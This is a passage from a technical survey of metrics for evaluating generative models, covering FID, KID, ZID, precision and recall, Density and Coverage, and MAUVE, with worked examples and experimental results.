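where $\Delta m_j$ is the difference between the average $j$th powers of the real and generated values. The three models that tie on FID no longer tie on KID, nor on KL divergence from the data to the model:

| Model | FID | KID | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.69 | 0.81 |
| Standard deviation 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.69 | 0.13 |
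| Mean 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.58 | 0.13 |

The model with too little variety is the best of the three by KID and by far the worst by KL divergence. A developer choosing between too little variety and too much would therefore make opposite choices under these two scores, and FID would give no guidance at all. (In 2,048 dimensions the exact trade-off depends on the embeddings, so this example shows only how far the formulas can disagree.)

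CMMD, another variant, applies MMD with a Gaussian kernel to embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) groups it with KID as a way to avoid FID's Gaussian assumption. The Gaussian kernel has a theoretical advantage over KID's cubic one, because it makes the MMD zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

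Sample size affects FID much more than KID. Two finite samples from the same distribution never have exactly the same mean and covariance, and these differences can only increase FID, so its estimates are too high on average. No unbiased estimator of FID exists. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should have an FID near zero, the estimate was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images. KID has an unbiased estimator, which was close to zero with only 2,000 images.

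Researchers usually deal with the bias in FID estimates by comparing FIDs only at the same sample size, but that isn't always enough, because the bias can differ between models. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order. Repeated estimates agreed closely, so the error would have been hard to notice.

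For ImageNet, the reference is usually the training set itself, which favors models that copy it. Vashist and colleagues calculated an FID of 0.85 for 50,000 photographs from the training set, while Yang and colleagues report 1.68 for 50,000 real photographs from outside it. The two teams ran separate evaluations, so the size of the gap is approximate, but its direction is what one would expect. A model that only reproduced training photographs would have a better FID than new real photographs. Even 10,000 training photographs, less than 1 percent of the set, had an FID of 4.13.

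### Noise that scores better than photographs

In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) lowered the FID of 512 random-noise images, each 64 by 64 pixels, by repeatedly adjusting their pixels so that the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings approached those of a set of real ImageNet photographs. The finished images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 other real photographs had an FID of 58.6 against the same reference set. KID was no worse for the noise either, with estimates of practically zero for both sets. When Chen repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the optimized noise had an FID of 31.1 and real images had an FID of 76.0.

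The figure of 58.6 is mostly due to the small sample. With unlimited data, two sets of real photographs would have an FID of zero. But 512 images can vary in at most 511 independent directions, and the embedding has 2,048, so the calculated variance of each set is exactly zero in at least 1,537 directions. These directions differ between the two sets, which raises the FID. The noise images avoided much of this increase because Chen fitted them to the particular reference photographs used in the test, including the chance features of that sample. The experiment therefore doesn't show that noise would score better than real photographs in a standard evaluation with 50,000 images, where the real ones score below 2.

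However, more data would not remove the underlying weakness. Chen proves that a mean and a covariance never identify a distribution $P$ if $P$ has a finite covariance and is not just a single point.

If $P$ is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is a different distribution, and its FID against $P$ is zero.

If $P$ is Gaussian, a distribution with only finitely many values can have the same mean and covariance. In one dimension, a variable that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian. In more dimensions, one can start from the mean of $P$, toss a separate fair coin for each direction in which $P$ varies independently, and move one standard deviation up or down along it.

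KID also gives the coin tosses a perfect score, because the average cube is zero for both the Gaussian and the coin. At least with unlimited data, no distribution can get a better FID or KID than the true one, so neither score is improper like the Parzen estimate. But they aren't strictly proper, because other distributions can tie with the true one.

Chen confirmed this on Inception embeddings of CIFAR-10 images, using fresh samples from an artificial distribution with two clusters and the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings. With 2,000 samples, the artificial distribution had an FID of 24.5, against 24.3 for real embeddings. With 25,000 samples, the figures were 2.00 and 1.99. The larger sample reduced the bias, but FID still could not separate the two. This is better evidence of the weakness than the noise pictures, because it doesn't rely on a small sample or on fitting the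 output to a particular reference. But the case is constructed, so it doesn't show how often real generators match the mean and covariance while getting the rest of the distribution badly wrong.

### ZID: a score, a test and a direction

Chen's proposed remedy, the Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic (ZID), produces an index for ranking models, a test of whether two sets differ, and an indication of whether the generated set varies too little or too much.

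The method adds up the similarity between all pairs of real images and, separately, between all pairs of generated images. It then combines the two totals into two numbers, $W$ and $D$. $W$ is a weighted sum in which each total is divided by one less than the number of images in its set. $D$ is the total for the real images minus the total for the generated ones.

If the two sets came from the same distribution, shuffling the labels "real" and "generated" would make no systematic difference, so shuffling gives an expected value and a standard deviation for both quantities. ZID measures how many standard deviations each quantity is from its expected value. MMD depends only on $W$, which works well when the two sets lie in different places, because the samples within each set are then unusually similar to each other.

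Chen (2026) explains in *Cursive* that when two sets differ in spread in high dimensions, the internal similarity of the tighter set rises above its expected value and that of the looser set falls below it. These changes largely cancel in $W$ but reinforce each other in $D$. In one simulation, where the difference in spread shrank as the number of dimensions grew, an earlier test that keeps the two sets' totals separate still detected the difference almost every time at 30,000 dimensions, while MMD detected it much less often.

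ZID calculates $W$ and $D$ with three measures of similarity, one based on ranked nearest neighbors and two on Gaussian kernels of different widths. This gives six standardized values. For each, it finds the probability $r$ of a value at least that extreme under a normal distribution, sorts the six probabilities from smallest to largest, and calculates

$$S=-\log\,\min\Big\{1,\;\min_{i=1,\dots,6}\frac{6\,r_{(i)}}{i}\Big\}$$

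A larger $S$ means a larger departure from the real data. One extreme value among the six is enough to raise $S$, even if the other five are unremarkable.

For the test, an evaluator shuffles the labels, for example 499 times, and recalculates $S$ each time. The p-value is the share of the 500 values, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. The third output is a direction, given by the sign of $D$, which is negative when the generated images are more alike than the real ones and positive when they are less alike. ZID reports a direction only when a separate shuffling check finds the $D$ values large enough and the clearly nonzero ones have the same sign.

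In the noise experiment, $S$ was 17.2 for the noise and 0.86 for the held-out photographs. None of the 499 shuffles produced a value as large as 17.2, but Chen treats this as descriptive, not as a valid p-value, because the noise images were not independent of the reference. The signs disagreed, so ZID reported no direction. Chen also compared mild and severe versions of eight artificial changes to CIFAR-10 embeddings. When the change was a loss of variety, FID ranked the severe version as worse in only 27 percent of pairs, KID in 64 percent and ZID in all of them. All three ranked nearly every pair correctly when the change was a simple shift. KID detected small shifts more often than ZID, and FID was better than ZID at detecting linear dependence between features.

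The direction reading is most useful for guidance, a setting in diffusion models that pushes each image to fit its category or prompt more strongly. Increasing it usually makes individual images more convincing and the set less varied. Chen generated 500 images for each of six ImageNet categories with a model called DiT-XL/2, at four guidance levels. In all six categories, ZID reported too much spread at level 1 and too little at levels 2, 4 and 8. One category, number 910 in ImageNet's list, shows why a direction is worth having:

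| Guidance | FID | ZID direction reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | +44.7 (too much spread) |
| 2 | 76.4 | −5.9 (too little) |
| 4 | 92.0 | −71.5 (too little) |
| 8 | 121.3 | −128.3 (too little) |

The first and last rows have almost the same FID for opposite reasons, so a developer would need to raise guidance in one case and lower it in the other.

SiT-XL/2, a related model, gave similar results. ZID indicated too much spread at level 1 in all six categories and too little at levels 4, 8 and 16. At level 2, it indicated too little spread in five categories and gave no direction in the sixth.

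ZID's ranking index still has its own trade-off. In two of the six DiT-XL/2 categories, the index was lowest at guidance level 1, while FID was lowest at level 2. KID agreed with the index in both. The index also depends on the sample size and the embedding, so scores from different studies aren't comparable. ZID's test rejected equality at every guidance level of DiT-XL/2, including the best one, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

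### Why single scores persist

Researchers need to rank models, but two scores can't rank two models if each model is better on one of them. Someone has to decide how much each quality matters, and a single score at least applies the same decision to every model. A single score can also be computed automatically during training, when human judging would be impractical. Bińkowski and colleagues used KID this way to adjust the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. Every 2,000 steps, a program checked whether the generator had improved on the version from 20,000 steps earlier, and it halved the learning rate after three checks in a row without improvement.

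FID is also quick to calculate once Inception has processed the images. Vashist and colleagues needed about 26 seconds for 100,000 generated and 100,000 real images. This speed makes it practical to test many variants of a method. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, tried several ways of combining diffusion models and found that combining them usually improved likelihood but did not consistently improve FID. Having human judges compare all of these variants would have been slow and expensive.

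Single scores can also be accurate when only one thing changes. Chen gradually reduced the variety of faces from the GAN StyleGAN2-ADA and compared 5,000 images at each setting with the model's unrestricted output. As variety fell, FID rose from 6.0 to 7.0, then 22.1, then 57.9. KID, ZID and MMD with a Gaussian kernel ranked the settings in the same order.

FID is still the most widely used score for image generators in 2026, according to Vashist and colleagues. *MIND* (2026) notes that FID usually requires 10,000 or 50,000 samples, and proposes comparing the embeddings along many one-dimensional projections instead of through a mean and covariance. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) reports that researchers accept a faster sampling method once its FID matches or beats the old one's, assuming that quality has not suffered. That assumption is unsafe, because the paper also reports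 that stronger guidance can improve individual images while making FID worse. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that results still depend heavily on the chosen set of real images when DINOv2, a newer network, replaces Inception, or when MMD replaces the Fréchet distance.

Small differences in FID between the best models no longer mean much. Vashist and colleagues compared two image generators, Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2, whose FIDs were 1.24 and 1.48. Applying the same formula to DINOv2 embeddings reversed their ranking, with Drifting-L scoring 213 and iMF-XL/2 scoring 139.

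Developers have also begun to train on the score itself. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned generators to minimize the Fréchet distance directly, using Inception or other networks to produce the embeddings. To check the results, they used a broader score called FDr⁶. It divides a model's Fréchet distance by that of real photographs from outside the training set, and averages this ratio over six embedding networks, so that those photographs score exactly 1. Their results for one small generator show how far the two scores can diverge:

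| Images | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Generator before fine-tuning | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Fine-tuned on Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Fine-tuned on SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Fine-tuned on Inception, SigLIP and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the generator on Inception gave it a better FID than real photographs but did not produce the best-looking images. Fine-tuning on SigLIP, a newer network, more than doubled the FID but still made the images look better than before. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the name "Fréchet hacking" for a related problem, in which training on fixed embeddings leaves mismatches that those embeddings don't capture. To address this, it adds an embedding that keeps changing as the generator improves.

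Yang and colleagues don't present FDr⁶ as a replacement for human judges. It still compares only means and covariances, and its value depends on which six networks the evaluator chooses.

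## Precision and recall: measuring quality and coverage separately

Precision and recall together can show whether a model has too little variety or too much, which FID alone can't. Precision is the share of a model's outputs that fall where real data lie, and recall is the share of real data that falls where the outputs lie. Both terms come from the evaluation of classifiers. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) defined them for comparing whole distributions, and most later measures of this kind either estimate the same quantities or modify them.

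### The part that two distributions share

Let $P$ be the reference distribution and $Q$ the model's distribution. Sajjadi and colleagues split each into a common part $\mu$ and a remainder:

$$P=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_P,\qquad Q=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

The remainder $\nu_P$ is real data the model misses, and $\nu_Q$ is output with no match in the real data. If such a split exists, the model has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$.

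In the small world of four equally common kinds, the narrow model makes only A. Its whole output is shared with the real distribution, but that shared part is only a quarter of the real data, so its maximum precision is 1 and its maximum recall is 0.25. The flawed model makes all four kinds and breaks half of its items, which gives it a maximum precision of 0.5 and a maximum recall of 1. The copyist gets 1 and 1, because it makes the four kinds in the right proportions and neither number depends on whether an item is new. (This is true if we count kinds. If every possible image were a separate outcome, the copyist would share almost nothing with $P$, and both numbers would be close to zero. The result therefore depends on how coarsely the evaluator groups the items.)

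A fifth model shows why a pair of numbers may not be enough. Suppose it makes flawless items of all four kinds, but 70 percent of them are A and only 10 percent each are B, C and D. We could say that it produces too much A, which is a loss of precision, or that it produces too little of everything else, which is a loss of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues allow both readings and everything in between, and report the results as a curve:

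$$\alpha(\lambda)=\sum_{\omega}\min\big(\lambda P(\omega),\,Q(\omega)\big),\qquad \beta(\lambda)=\frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

The sum runs over all possible outcomes $\omega$, here the kinds of item, and each positive value of $\lambda$ gives one point on the curve. For the unbalanced model, three of the points are:

| $\lambda$ | Precision | Recall | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 60 percent of the output is surplus A |
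| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | The mismatch counts equally against both |
| 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 64 percent of the real data is B, C and D that the model undersupplies |

At $\lambda=1$, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The curve therefore extends this older single-number distance. For the unbalanced model, the distance is 0.45.

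The highest precision on the curve is the share of the output that could occur in the real data at all, and the highest recall is the share of the real data that the model could produce at all. Both are 1 for the unbalanced model, so these two end points alone don't distinguish it from a perfect model.

### Dropping a class and adding a class

For images, Sajjadi and colleagues estimated $P$ and $Q$ by clustering. They converted real and generated images to Inception embeddings, pooled them, and used k-means to sort them into 20 clusters. They then calculated what share of the real images and what share of the generated images fell in each cluster, and put these two histograms into the formula. Because k-means starts from random positions, they ran it several times and averaged the curves.

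"Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall" tested its precision-recall curves on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. It used test images from the first five classes as the real data. In place of a model's output, it used training images from only the first class, then from the first two, and so on up to all ten. The four-class and six-class sets had similar FIDs but very different curves. The four-class set lacked one real class, so it would ideally reach a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. With one extra class, the six-class set would ideally reach a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1. The Inception Score, which uses no real data, mostly kept rising even as the sets gained the five classes absent from the real data.

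Two GANs trained on MNIST digits both had an FID of 49, but one made clear images of only some of the digits and the other made poor images of all ten. The first had higher precision at recall levels below about 0.6, and the second had higher precision above that. Results from a separate digit classifier supported this. Its average confidence was 96.7 percent on the first model's images and 88.6 percent on the second's, and by its counts the second model's images were spread much more evenly across the digits.

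Comparing hundreds of curves by eye is impractical, so Sajjadi and colleagues reduced each curve to two scores, using a weighted average of precision $p$ and recall $r$:

$$F_b=(1+b^2)\,\frac{p\,r}{b^2p+r}$$

"Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall" summarizes each precision-recall curve by its highest $F_b$ score for $b=8$, which gives most of the weight to recall, and for $b=1/8$, which gives most of it to precision. The paper compares seven types of GAN with variational autoencoders on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using 100 settings for each. The autoencoders generally had lower precision, higher recall or both, which matches their reputation for blurry but varied pictures.

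### Drawing balls around images

Clustering works badly when many of a model's outputs fall in a small region. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) suggests that k-means may then put these outputs in clusters of their own. If those clusters contain no real images, the outputs count as unrealistic however good they look.

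Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore gave up the curve and estimated only its two end points, using nearest neighbors:

1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, and convert each into an embedding with VGG-16, an image classifier.
2. For every real image, measure the distance to its third-nearest real neighbor, and draw a ball of that radius around it. Together, the balls approximate the region where real images lie.
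3. Precision is the share of generated images inside at least one of these balls.
4. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images inside at least one of them.

In symbols, with real embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_N$, generated embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_M$, and $B_k$ for the ball that reaches an item's $k$th-nearest neighbor in its own set,

$$\text{precision}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \mathbf 1\Big[y_j\in\bigcup_i B_k(x_i)\Big],\qquad \text{recall}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\Big[x_i\in\bigcup_j B_k(y_j)\Big]$$

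where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The balls are small where images are plentiful and large where they are sparse. A larger $k$ makes all of them bigger and raises both scores, so the absolute values mean little unless $k$ is known. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose $k=3$ because it usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1. The calculation took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, compared with four for FID.

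### The truncation experiment

The method was tested on StyleGAN, a GAN for pictures of faces, because truncation can change the model's quality and variety in a known direction. StyleGAN turns a random list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a face. Truncation, which resembles guidance in diffusion models, pulls every latent vector toward the average one, scaling the distance between them by a factor $\psi$. At $\psi=1$ the model is unrestricted, and at $\psi=0$ it makes practically the same face every time. Lower values generally give more convincing but less varied faces.

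As Kynkäänniemi and colleagues raised the truncation parameter $\psi$ from 0 to 1, nearest-neighbor precision fell and recall rose from zero, as they expected. With the clustering method, precision and recall both rose, and the rise in precision wrongly implied that the most heavily truncated faces were the least realistic.

They also compared four StyleGAN setups that differed in truncation and training time:

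| Setup | What the faces look like | Nearest-neighbor scores | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very good, very alike | High precision, low recall | Poor |
| B | Good, more varied | Slightly lower precision, higher recall | Close to D |
| C | More varied still, some distorted | Lower precision, higher recall | Best |
| D | Varied, nearly all broken | Much lower precision, recall preserved | Close to B |

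Setups B and D have almost the same FID, although it is hard to think of an application where D would be preferable to B. The clustering method did no better, giving B, C and D practically perfect scores and A the lowest precision.

FID can also be good when a model's samples lack variety. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, had a good FID for lemons and broccoli but very low recall. Pictures within these classes don't differ much, so a model can lose most of the variation while the embeddings of its images stay close to those of real images.

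However, recall measures only how far the outputs extend. In another experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random share of StyleGAN's latent vectors with the average one, so the model produced its most typical face more often. Precision rose because that face is convincing. Recall also rose slightly, because the balls around the outputs grow when there are fewer distinct outputs. FID got worse, so the researchers recommend using precision and recall alongside a score like FID.

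Researchers also disagree about what precision should be at $\psi=0$, where the output is a single image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expect a value of 1. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, argue that it should be 0, because a continuous distribution of faces gives any one exact image a probability of zero, so $P$ and $Q$ do not overlap. This follows from the 2018 definition, which measures overlap between distributions, so extreme repetition lowers precision as well as recall. But if precision is supposed to measure fidelity, 1 seems like the better answer, since repeating a flawless face does not make it less convincing.

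### What one outlier does

An outlier among the real items can inflate precision because its ball is large. Suppose that four real items lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and that $k=1$. The items at 0, 1 and 2 each have a neighbor at distance 1, so their balls have radius 1 and together cover −1 to 3. The outlier at 10 has its nearest neighbor at 2, so its ball has radius 8 and covers 2 to 18. A generated item at 15 falls inside that ball and counts as realistic, so a model that produced only 15s would have a precision of 1.

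Recall is vulnerable to outliers among the generated items, which are often more common than outliers among the real items because models make mistakes. Suppose a model produces two items, at −20 and 30. They are 50 apart, so each gets a ball of radius 50, and these balls contain all four real items. Recall is 1, although neither output is near the real data.

In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), Naeem, Oh and colleagues found the same effect in generated faces and bedrooms. They separated StyleGAN's output into ordinary images and outliers, with ten ordinary images for each outlier. The outliers were more distorted, but adding them back raised recall by more than 11 percent for faces and 15 percent for bedrooms.

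### Density and Coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements. Density replaces precision, and counts how many real items' balls contain each generated item instead of asking whether any of them does:

$$\text{Density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^M\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[y_j\in B_k(x_i)\big]$$

On the line, a generated item at 1 lies in the balls around 0, 1 and 2 (the edge of a ball counts as inside). An item at 15 lies only in the ball around 10. The first item therefore scores 3 and the second scores 1, although both count equally towards precision.

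Coverage, with a capital C, replaces recall. It is the share of real items whose balls contain at least one generated item:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[\text{some } y_j\in B_k(x_i)\big]$$

Coverage uses balls around real items only, so a strange output can't create a large ball. The outputs at −20 and 30 have a Coverage of 0. A model that produced only 15s would have a Coverage of 0.25, and one that produced only 1s would have 0.75. An evaluator can also calculate the balls once per dataset rather than once per model. In the StyleGAN test, adding the outliers raised Coverage by less than 2 percent.

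Another advantage is that Naeem and colleagues could calculate a perfect model's expected scores. Expected Density is exactly 1. For Coverage, a real item's ball contains no generated items exactly when its $k$ nearest neighbors, among all the other real and generated items, are all real. When the two sets are large, equal in size and drawn from the same distribution, each neighbor is as likely to be real as generated, so this happens with probability $1/2^k$. Expected Coverage is therefore $1-1/2^k$, or 0.969 for the recommended $k=5$, whatever the data look like.

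Nearest-neighbor precision and recall have no such simple formula, and they can be far below 1 for a perfect model. Naeem and colleagues compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian and got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, while Density was 1.06 and Coverage was 0.97. Sykes and colleagues later found a similar gap between two sets of landscape images generated with the same model, prompt and settings. The 2019 method gave a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, while Coverage was again 0.97.

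Coverage also falls when a kind of item becomes rare in the output without disappearing. Naeem and colleagues took a distribution with ten modes and gradually shifted the simulated output toward one of them. Recall didn't change until that mode made up 90 percent of the output, but Coverage fell steadily. The argument about neighbors explains why. If a model makes some kind of item at a tenth of its real frequency, each neighbor of a real item of that kind is real with probability 10/11. The five nearest neighbors are all real with probability $(10/11)^5$, or 0.62, so Coverage for that kind is only 0.38. By the same calculation, the unbalanced model from the small world would have a Coverage of 0.86, although its maximum recall is 1.

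These figures assume equal numbers of real and generated items. With far more generated items, even a rare kind would eventually land in every ball, and Coverage would approach 1.

A pair of scores can also reveal a loss of variety that has little effect on likelihood. Naeem and colleagues compared a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST with a truncated version of it. With truncation, a likelihood-based measure of how well the model reconstructed test digits barely changed, from 41.4 to 40.2, as did Density, from 0.208 to 0.205. Coverage, however, fell from 0.411 to 0.291. Unlike in StyleGAN, truncation therefore reduced variety without improving quality.

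Density can exceed 1, so a higher value isn't always better. On the line, a model that produced only 1s would have a Density of 3, and one that produced only 15s would have a Density of 1, the expected score of a perfect model. A larger $k$ reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With $k=5$, for example, an item inside a single ball adds only 0.2. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example in which outliers in the real data inflate Density, and proposes a version that limits the size of the balls. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found Density unreliable as the number of samples grew.

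### Typical items and possible items

Nearest-neighbor precision and recall check whether an item lies inside a region, so they don't measure how probability is distributed within it. Alaa and colleagues use their cat example to show the problem. Suppose a model generates every breed but mostly produces caracals, which are rare in the real data. Its images cover everything real cats can look like and nothing else, so its precision and recall are both perfect. A better model, with roughly the right proportions of breeds but slightly shifted images, would score lower.

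They fix this by shrinking the region. The $\alpha$-support of a distribution is the smallest region that contains a share $\alpha$ of its probability, so the 0.5-support holds the most typical half of the items. $\alpha$-precision is the share of generated items that fall in the $\alpha$-support of the real data, and $\beta$-recall is the share of real items that fall in the $\beta$-support of the generated data. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are thresholds that the evaluator sets, whereas in Sajjadi and colleagues' notation they are the scores. At a threshold of 1, the two measures reduce to ordinary precision and recall.

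For a perfect model, $\alpha$-precision equals $\alpha$ at every threshold. If half of the real cats are typical, half of the generated cats should be too. Alaa and colleagues prove that $\alpha$-precision and $\beta$-recall match their thresholds everywhere only if the two distributions are identical. They summarize each curve by its average distance from this ideal, rescaled so that 1 is perfect:

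$$IP_\alpha=1-2\int_0^1|P_\alpha-\alpha|\,d\alpha,\qquad IR_\beta=1-2\int_0^1|R_\beta-\beta|\,d\beta$$

Here $P_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-precision and $R_\beta$ the $\beta$-recall.

The three Gaussian models that tied with an FID of 0.25 make a useful test. Since they and the standard Gaussian that serves as the real data can all produce any number, their ordinary precision and recall are 1. Their scores under the new definitions are:

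| Model | $\alpha$-precision at 0.5 | $\beta$-recall at 0.5 | $IP_\alpha$ | $IR_\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Standard deviation 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The middle columns distinguish the three failures. For the model with too little variety, 82 percent of its output falls among the most typical half of real values, while the typical half of its output covers only 26 percent of real values. The integrated scores lose this information because they treat a curve above the ideal line the same as a curve below it. They rank the three models but can't show which one has too little variety, so looking at the curves would be safer.

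To estimate the supports, Alaa and colleagues train a network to map the real data into a sphere, with typical items near the center. The $\alpha$-support is a smaller sphere with the same center. For recall, they leave out the least typical outputs and check whether each real item's ball contains at least one of the rest, as Coverage does.

Alaa and colleagues tried the scores on records of 99,557 Brazilian COVID-19 patients. Four generative models each produced an artificial version of the records. For each version, the researchers trained a program to predict which patients would die, then tested it on real patients. The artificial data with the highest ordinary precision led to a program with an AUC of 0.55, hardly better than the 0.5 from guessing. (AUC is the probability that the program rates a random patient who died as being at higher risk than a random survivor.) The data with the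 highest $IP_\alpha$ led to an AUC of 0.79. FID and Parzen estimates also ranked the four models correctly, so the advantage seems to come from taking density into account rather than from this particular score. Four models are also very few for a comparison. The researchers add a third score, authenticity, for copied records.

### MAUVE for text

Generated text can fail in the same two ways. A model may produce text that people would hardly ever write, such as the same sentence over and over, or it may be unable to produce much of what they do write. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, measure both with KL divergences. A plain KL divergence is infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to something that the other produces, so they compare each distribution with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$. Varying $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 traces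 a curve with the coordinates

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

The first coordinate falls when the model produces unnatural text, and the second falls when the model fails to produce some natural text. MAUVE is the area under this curve and equals 1 only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The constant $c$, usually 5, spreads out the values without changing the order of the curves.

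The estimation resembles the 2018 method for images. An evaluator embeds human and generated passages with a language model, sorts them into clusters (500 by default) with k-means, and compares the two histograms.

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on text from GPT-2, an early language model, using different ways of choosing the next token. Always taking the most probable token produces repetitive text, which scored 0.02 on MAUVE. Drawing tokens at random with the model's own probabilities scored 0.88. Nucleus sampling, which does the same after discarding the least probable tokens, scored 0.94. Human raters also preferred nucleus sampling to plain random sampling. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with ratings of how human-like the text was, compared with 0.81 for the text's perplexity under another model. These correlations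 are imprecise because there were only eight combinations. All eight also used versions of GPT-2, whose text is much easier to tell from human writing than a current model's.

MAUVE's curve separates the two kinds of error, but the MAUVE score is the area under that curve, which combines them. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ reflects the curve and leaves the area unchanged. A model that made flawless items of only two of the four kinds, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, would therefore get the same score as the flawed model, which has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Finding out which problem a language model has requires looking at the curve.

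### Estimating whole curves with classifiers

Recent work has returned to the 2018 curve with a better way to estimate it. Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*, showed that each point on the curve is the lowest possible error of a classifier that tries to tell real items from generated ones:

$$\alpha(\lambda)=\min_f\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{FPR}(f)+\mathrm{FNR}(f)\big]$$

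FPR is the share of real items that the classifier $f$ labels generated, and FNR is the share of generated items that it labels real. For each kind of item, answering "generated" adds $\lambda P$ to the weighted error, and answering "real" adds $Q$. The best classifier always picks the answer that adds less, so its total error is the sum of $\min(\lambda P,Q)$, which is the formula from 2018. For the unbalanced model at $\lambda=1$, it labels every A generated and everything else real. It is wrong about 25 percent of the real items and 30 percent of the generated ones, for a total of 0.55.

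This version works for continuous data without any clustering. Its main drawback is that it overestimates both precision and recall when the classifier makes more errors than the best possible one. Simon and colleagues trained neural networks for the task. Sykes and colleagues classify each item by a vote among its nearest neighbors, which requires no training. They draw the neighbors from half of the data and test the classifier on the other half. The number of neighbors grows with the square root of the sample size, for example 100 neighbors for 10,000 items. They prove that this estimate approaches the true curve as the sample grows.

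The estimated curve may approach the true curve extremely slowly as samples are added. For a related method that estimates the two densities, the average error has a proven upper limit proportional to $N^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of dimensions. With 64 dimensions, halving that limit takes $2^{66}$ times as many samples. The actual error may shrink faster than the limit, but embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where the limit shrinks even more slowly.

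In this framework, the precision of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues and a precision version of Coverage both estimate one end of a curve. Sykes and colleagues think that the end points are the wrong thing to estimate. If $P$ is white noise and $Q$ is one picture of a dog with a trace of Gaussian noise added, both distributions give every possible image a nonzero probability. Maximum precision and recall are therefore both 1, even though samples from the two distributions look nothing alike.

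Researchers often test precision and recall metrics by moving two Gaussians apart, and are satisfied when both scores fall. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, point out that the true end points of the precision-recall curve are the same at any distance. The scores fall because the metrics estimate these end points badly, which accidentally makes them more useful. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but a practitioner might reasonably keep using the metrics because their scores fall as the distributions separate.

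No method for estimating the curves was best in all of the 2025 experiments. On mixtures of Gaussians in 64 dimensions, the neighbor vote and a curve based on Coverage were close to the true curve, while a curve based on the 2019 method was too high. The 2019 version did better when Sykes and colleagues fitted Gaussians to embeddings of real and StyleGAN faces. The true overlap in that test was close to zero in high dimensions, which favored a method that tends to underestimate.

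They also used a version of Stable Diffusion to generate 40,000 pictures with the prompt "butterfly" and 40,000 with "blue butterfly", and treated the first set as the real data. The 2019 method gave the blue set a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.21, which suggests that the set mainly lacked variety. The Coverage version gave a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.42, which suggests that the set mainly contained pictures that didn't belong. Looking at the pictures didn't settle which method was right. The blue butterflies varied less in color and pose, as expected, but their backgrounds varied more than those of the blue butterflies in the general set, which were mostly on white.

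## How far precision and recall estimates can be trusted

The butterfly pictures couldn't show which method was right, because nobody knows their true precision and recall. Artificial data makes such a test possible, because the experimenter chooses both distributions and so knows roughly what the answer should be. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested twelve metrics this way and concluded that all of them are flawed.

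### Six requirements and thirty criteria

Räisä and colleagues begin with six things that a metric for generated data should do:

1. Serve a purpose. It should measure something of direct interest, give interpretable information about how real and generated data differ, or stand in for a measure that is impractical to use.
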